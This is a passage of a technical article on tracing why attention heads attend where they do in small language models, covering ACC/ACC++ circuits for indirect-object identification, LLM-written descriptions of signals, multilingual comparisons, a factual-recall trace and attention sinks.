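For the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the name mover head (9, 9) attends from the final "to" to "Kelly". One of its destination-side signals comes from head (8, 6), which wrote it at "to" while attending to "Jack". The next step is to find why (8, 6) attended to "Jack". The source-side signals come from components that wrote at "Kelly", so tracing them continues from that token. The trace therefore moves backwards through the sentence as well as through the layers.

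Another of their examples has numbers for the first step. Gemma-2 2B read an English sentence ending in "a book and a card", followed by the French translation up to "un livre et une". It gave "carte" a probability of 0.99. Eight components added a total of 21.9 to the logit of "carte":

| Components | Contribution to the logit of "carte" |
|---|---|
| Four MLPs (layers 20, 22, 23 and 24) | 14.8 |
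| Heads (18, 6) and (19, 1), attending from "une" to "card" | 4.1 |
| Head (25, 7), attending from "une" to itself | 1.3 |
| The embedding of "une" | 1.8 |

When Franco and colleagues started from the runner-up, "lettre", the list contained only MLP 24 and head (25, 7). The two heads that attend to the English word therefore favour "carte" in particular. This is consistent with their finding that deleting the English sentence lowered the probability of "carte" to about 0.08.

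The example also shows how much a circuit can leave out. MLPs supplied two thirds of the total here, but the search can't continue through them. It can continue only through the three heads, which supplied about a quarter.

The circuit also leaves out how the source token came to hold the content that a head copies, because the searches trace only what made the head attend. This matters little for a name mover, because the name is already in the source token's embedding. It matters more if earlier layers had to compute the copied information.

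### How large the circuits are

Franco and colleagues compared average circuit sizes under the two methods:

| Task and model | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 33 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 4.1 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 2.4 |
| Gendered pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 | 115 |
| Gendered pronouns, GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 | 9.4 |
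| Gendered pronouns, Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 | 2.5 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 | 7.3 |
| Greater-than, Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 | 2.0 |

The number of nodes fell less steeply. On IOI it went from 688 to 87 in Gemma-2 2B and from 205 to 85 in GPT-2 small. (GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, but a component counts separately at each token where it takes part.)

Because the search is recursive, a modest reduction in the number of upstream heads found at each step can make the whole circuit much smaller. If one method finds four upstream heads for every attention decision and another finds two, then three steps back the first has up to 64 heads to explain and the second has up to 8. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers and the other two models have 12, so small reductions can compound over more steps in Gemma. This may be why its ratios are so much higher. ACC++ also stops each search at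 a higher attention weight than ACC does, and the effect of that difference compounds in the same way, so we can't tell from the table how much of the reduction comes from better selection.

A small circuit is easier to read, but it is useful only if it contains the right parts. To check this, Franco and Crovella compared ACC's circuits with the first published circuit for each task and model. Precision is the share of the traced circuit that belongs to the reference, recall is the share of the reference that appears in the traced circuit, and F1 is their harmonic mean. For example, a traced circuit with 40 heads that includes 20 of the 26 IOI heads found by Wang and colleagues would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.61.

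They found ACC comparable to three patching-based methods, and Franco and colleagues report similar scores for ACC++. The three methods were ACDC, which tests connections one at a time; edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all connections from gradients; and edge pruning, which learns which connections to keep. Unlike ACC++, all three need contrasting prompts.

I would not read these scores as accuracy, since the references are not ground truth. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by patching and averaging over many prompts. A component that matters on only some prompts may be missing from the reference, and a trace that correctly includes it would then lose precision.

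### Putting a signal into words

An edge in the circuit is a vector, and a reader can't tell what it means from its numbers alone. Franco and colleagues adapted a method for describing sparse autoencoder features so that it produces a short description of each signal.

Attention depends on a match between two tokens, so they first pair each signal with the direction it matches on the other token. For a destination-side signal p of length 1, this is the unit vector q that gives the highest score p^T Ω q:

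q = Ω^T p / |Ω^T p|

If p is a singular direction u_k, then q is v_k. If p combines several singular directions, q combines the corresponding v directions, with more weight on those with larger singular values. In our small example, p = (1, 0) is 0.6 u_1 + 0.8 u_2. Multiplying by Ω^T gives 6 v_1 + 4 v_2, so v_1 contributes more to q than v_2 does, even though u_1 contributes less to p than u_2.

The next step is to find text in which the pair is active. The researchers ran the model on 10,000 sequences from The Pile, cut into chunks of 32 tokens, and scored every pair of tokens by

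(x_d·p)(q·x_s)

They gave the 40 highest-scoring excerpts, with both tokens marked, to a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote one short description. A second model, Gemma-3-27B, then judged whether the marked tokens fitted the description in each of 40 excerpts, a mix of 20 from the original set and 20 random ones.

The top excerpts for one signal from head (8, 6) to the name mover (9, 9) included numbered variables in computer code, the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2, and assignments to y after assignments to x. The signal's description was "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence", which is a name in the IOI prompt.

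The score has two weaknesses as a way of finding examples. Two negative projections multiply to a positive number, so a pair of tokens that both contain the opposite of the signal can also score highly. The score also ignores competing source tokens, so the head may not have attended to the marked pair.

### How little a description needs to pass

A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts its description significantly more often on the top excerpts than on the random ones. Franco and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, corrected so that about 5% of the signals that pass should be false positives. They applied it to the signals from 100 IOI prompts:

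| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
| Share that passed | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Judge's median accuracy | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and the median for sparse autoencoder features in earlier work was 0.76.

The test is easy to pass. At GPT-2 small's overall pass rate, the corrected cutoff is a p-value of about 0.03. If the judge accepts a description for 17 of the 20 top excerpts and 10 of the 20 random ones, the p-value is 0.02, so the signal passes even though its description also fits half of the random excerpts. Franco and colleagues say the criterion is meant to separate signal from noise and doesn't fully measure a description's quality.

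The judge's 20 top excerpts also come from the 40 that the first model was given when it wrote the description. A description that just lists what those excerpts have in common would therefore do well, and testing whether it generalises would require new excerpts. The first model was also supposed to decline unless it was more than 90% certain, but it declined for fewer than 1% of signals in each model. So a fluent description is not evidence that a signal has a clear meaning.

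The low share in Gemma-2 2B is a concern for a method meant to scale, because Gemma is the largest of the three models. Gemma's signals may represent mixtures of features, or the features may be too subtle for the two language models to describe from 32-token excerpts. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

### The order of the names changes the circuit

Because each prompt has its own circuit, we can ask whether a model solves the same task the same way every time. Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The orders are ABBA, where the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John"), and BABA, where the subject comes first ("John and Mary … John"). They traced the prompts that each model answered correctly.

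They represented each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the singular direction it used, and compared circuits by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of two sets' combined elements that appear in both. If one circuit contains elements 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another contains 3, 4 and 5, they share two of five elements, so the distance is 0.6. They then repeatedly merged the closest groups of circuits.

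In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, ABBA or BABA, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they tended somewhat to separate by name order, but several groups mixed both orders and wordings. The groups became clearer when the comparison included edges as well as components, and clearer still when it included singular directions. The sets didn't record token positions, so the split in GPT-2 small isn't merely due to the names swapping places.

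Franco and colleagues chose one representative circuit from each group, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. For each head, they summed the signals arriving on one side, source or destination, scaled the sum to length 1, and compared it between circuits. Head (5, 9) received almost identical signals in both circuits. Head (3, 2) in the BABA circuit received destination-side signals much like those of head (4, 7) in the ABBA circuit, so different heads may do similar work. The name mover (9, 9) appeared in both circuits, but the cosine similarity between its signals in the two circuits was negative on the destination side and near zero on the source side.

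In the BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads write the "second item in a parallel pair" feature at "Kelly". Head (8, 6) writes a matching feature at "to", which leads head (9, 9) to attend to "Kelly" instead of "Jack". In the ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so this can't work. The signals for that prompt have vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

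The negative similarity fits well with an intervention by Merullo and colleagues on the same name mover, in which reversing the sign of one signal changed which name the head attended to less. Two quite different methods therefore point to a position signal whose sign depends on the order of the names. This agreement is stronger evidence than the descriptions, which a single language model wrote after reading excerpts.

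Besides position, both circuits use a cue about word type. Five MLPs mark the indirect object as a proper noun, and a matching feature at "to" makes heads (9, 9) and (10, 0) attend more to the indirect object. In the BABA circuit, the mark from MLP 0 also helps determine where the heads that write the "second item" feature attend.

Pythia's sensitivity to wording may simply come from small differences between prompts, such as a repeated word. Franco and colleagues compared a prompt in which two people "were working at the store" with one in which they "were commuting to the station". The circuits were very similar, and most matching signals came through the same heads with different names or objects. But the second prompt has an extra "to", and head (4, 5) was also active at its final "to". The researchers suggest the model needs to distinguish the two occurrences of "to". If so, some of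 Pythia's clusters reflect small additions to a shared mechanism.

### Four languages, many of the same heads

The multilingual test ran Gemma-2 2B and mGPT, which was trained on many languages, on 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The prompts used matching templates and names natural to each language. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages.

The signals were less uniform. In mGPT, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language within each order. In Gemma, they grouped by language but not by name order. So at least some signals are specific to a language even when the components that exchange them are shared, which comparing only the lists of heads would not have shown.

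Franco and colleagues then tested whether related languages have more similar circuits. For each pair of languages, they averaged the Jaccard distance over 142 to 193 matched pairs of prompts and compared it with distances from URIEL+, a database of linguistic properties:

| | Syntactic distance | Genetic distance (family relationship) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT | r = 0.83 | r = 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | r = 0.80 | r = 0.84 |

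The correlations are high, but the four languages make only six pairs, three between English and a Romance language and three between Romance languages. Any measure that sets English apart would therefore produce a high correlation, even if it failed to rank the Romance languages correctly. Related languages also share many similar words, which could make their circuits more alike without any similarity in how the model handles grammar. Four other kinds of linguistic distance, including geographic and phonological, showed no significant correlation. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, and stronger evidence would require languages from several more families.

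### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A factual question tests the method on something less artificial than IOI. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-2 2B correctly answers "Austin". The trace runs roughly as follows:

1. The embedding of "Dallas" supplies signals described as names of major cities beginning with D and as references to Dallas, Texas.
2. A head moves information about "state" to "containing". Another then attends from "Dallas" to "containing" and adds a feature described as "predictable continuations" to "Dallas".
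3. Head (16, 3) attends from "is" to "capital", which brings the subject of the question to the final token.
4. MLP 17 writes a feature at "is" that makes head (18, 5) look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas".
5. Head (18, 5) moves information about "Austin" to "is". MLPs 18 and 21 and head (22, 0) reinforce it.

The example comes from work on attribution graphs, which Anthropic (2025) describes as representing one run of a model as a graph of causes. The first of these graphs covered MLP computations but did not explain why heads attend where they do. The ACC++ trace adds the particular heads and MLPs involved, and it uses the original model instead of the earlier graphs' trained replacement.

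The most informative link is the one from MLP 17 to head (18, 5), because it explains why the model attends to "Dallas" just before it answers. But the trace doesn't explain how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". Either earlier layers had already stored something about Austin at "Dallas", or the head's own value and output weights turned "Dallas" into "Austin". The search covers neither possibility. It also stops at MLP 17, so we don't learn what caused that MLP to output a signal for a geographic association.

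Several descriptions are too general to explain much. "Predictable continuations" would fit almost any prompt with a clear answer. In another trace, the prompt states that Jordan's sport is basketball, and the model has to name Tom Brady's. The head that attends to "Brady" does so because of a signal with a similarly vague description, "completion of words or phrases".

The descriptions in these traces also didn't go through the judging procedure. Franco and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to write them because they wanted the best available descriptions for a few examples. They then selected the main paths by inspection, with help from Claude, so the diagrams are tidy partly because of editing. The full graphs are available for checking. A direct test would be to replace the signal from MLP 17 with its value from a question that doesn't concern places, and check whether (18, 5) still attends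 to "Dallas".

### Control signals and attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on a token that has little to do with the text, usually the first one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Because attention weights must add up to 1, a head can't attend to nothing. The 2024 tracing work left these cases out, but a search for causes can treat them like any other attention decision.

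Using ACC, Franco and Crovella found what they call control signals, which are responsible for attention sinks. On IOI prompts, these signals were in the source tokens for GPT-2 small and the destination tokens for Gemma-2 2B. They also reported a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to three interacting parts. MLP 0 turns the first token's position vector into a vector with a few extremely large entries. The key weights of later heads respond strongly to those entries, and the resulting keys line up with the heads' query biases.

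The query bias adds to each source's score an amount that doesn't depend on the destination token. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this amount is unusually large for the first token in most of the deeper layers.

For example, let √R = 1, and suppose the bias adds 6 to the score of the first of 14 source tokens and nothing to the others. If nothing else contributes to the scores, the first token gets a weight of 0.97. If the destination also contains a signal that gives "Mary" a score of 9, "Mary" gets a weight of 0.95. The head therefore attends mostly to the first token, the sink, unless another token scores higher.

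This may be why ACC found the control signals of GPT-2 small on the source side. In the example, removing everything that upstream components wrote into the destination leaves the query bias in place, so the head still attends to the first token. Removing what MLP 0 wrote into the source tokens stops this. Gemma-2 2B has no query bias, so upstream components must provide the corresponding content at the destination, and a search can find it there.

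Ran-Milo and colleagues tested their account on 300 excerpts of 40 tokens from movie reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average weight on the first token from the second half of each excerpt:

| Change to the model | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
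| Swap MLP 0's positional output between positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap only the raw position vectors at that point | 0.557 |
| Delete the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest entries | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

If attention were spread evenly, each position would get a weight of about 0.034. Changing the first position vector therefore removes the sink, while deleting the word has almost no effect. Without the query bias, the weight is still about seven times the even level, so content from upstream components must also contribute.

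The account also suggests one source of the coordination among heads. A single MLP writes a vector at the first token, and heads in many later layers respond to it, so they don't need signals from one another to attend to the same token.

This circuit can't explain sinks in general, because models without query biases, without MLPs or without position vectors also have sinks. Researchers disagree about the common cause. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studied a task in which a model must output the average of all preceding tokens when it sees a trigger, and zero otherwise. He proved that softmax attention can solve the task only by forming a sink. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, can solve it without one.

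*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes sinks to massive activations, the extremely large entries described above, rather than to softmax. On this account, the large entries make the first token's representation rigid, so its keys and queries become very similar. Intervening on these activations made the sink much weaker but didn't eliminate it. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) take a geometric view in *What Are You Sinking?*, arguing that sinks provide fixed reference points for a model's representations and emerge very early in training.

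These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. The account based on massive activations describes how a model makes one token stand out. The proof gives a reason training might favour such a token, but it doesn't show that the heads of real language models learn tasks like the one in the proof. ACC's control signals belong with the first explanation, because they identify the content that makes a head attend to the sink on a given prompt.

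Even a complete answer to that question would not explain what the head does there. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two uses of sinks that look the same in an attention map. In one, the sink's value vector (what the head copies from it) is close to zero, so the head does nothing. In the other, the value vector has an ordinary length, and the head copies the same content to many tokens.

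They prove a bound for the first case. If a head gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε and its output is no longer than δ, the length of the sink's value vector is at most

(δ + ε V) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value vector. With a weight of 0.95, an output no longer than 0.1 and V = 1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.16.

In a toy model that had to output zero for some tokens and copy the others, Fesser and colleagues found that the QK matrix developed one dominant singular value, whose direction detected which tokens to ignore. A search for the cause of the attention might then need only one dimension, as with the other signals we have seen. They also found both uses in large vision transformers. In sinks of the first kind, setting the value vector to zero made little difference to the final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary value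 vector was disruptive. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed the representations substantially.

They didn't test language models, so we don't know how the control signals in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B divide between the two uses. Measuring the value vector at the sink for each head that receives such a signal would show this. If the vector is close to zero, the signal turns that head off. If not, the head is copying something from the first token, and the circuit should include what it copies.
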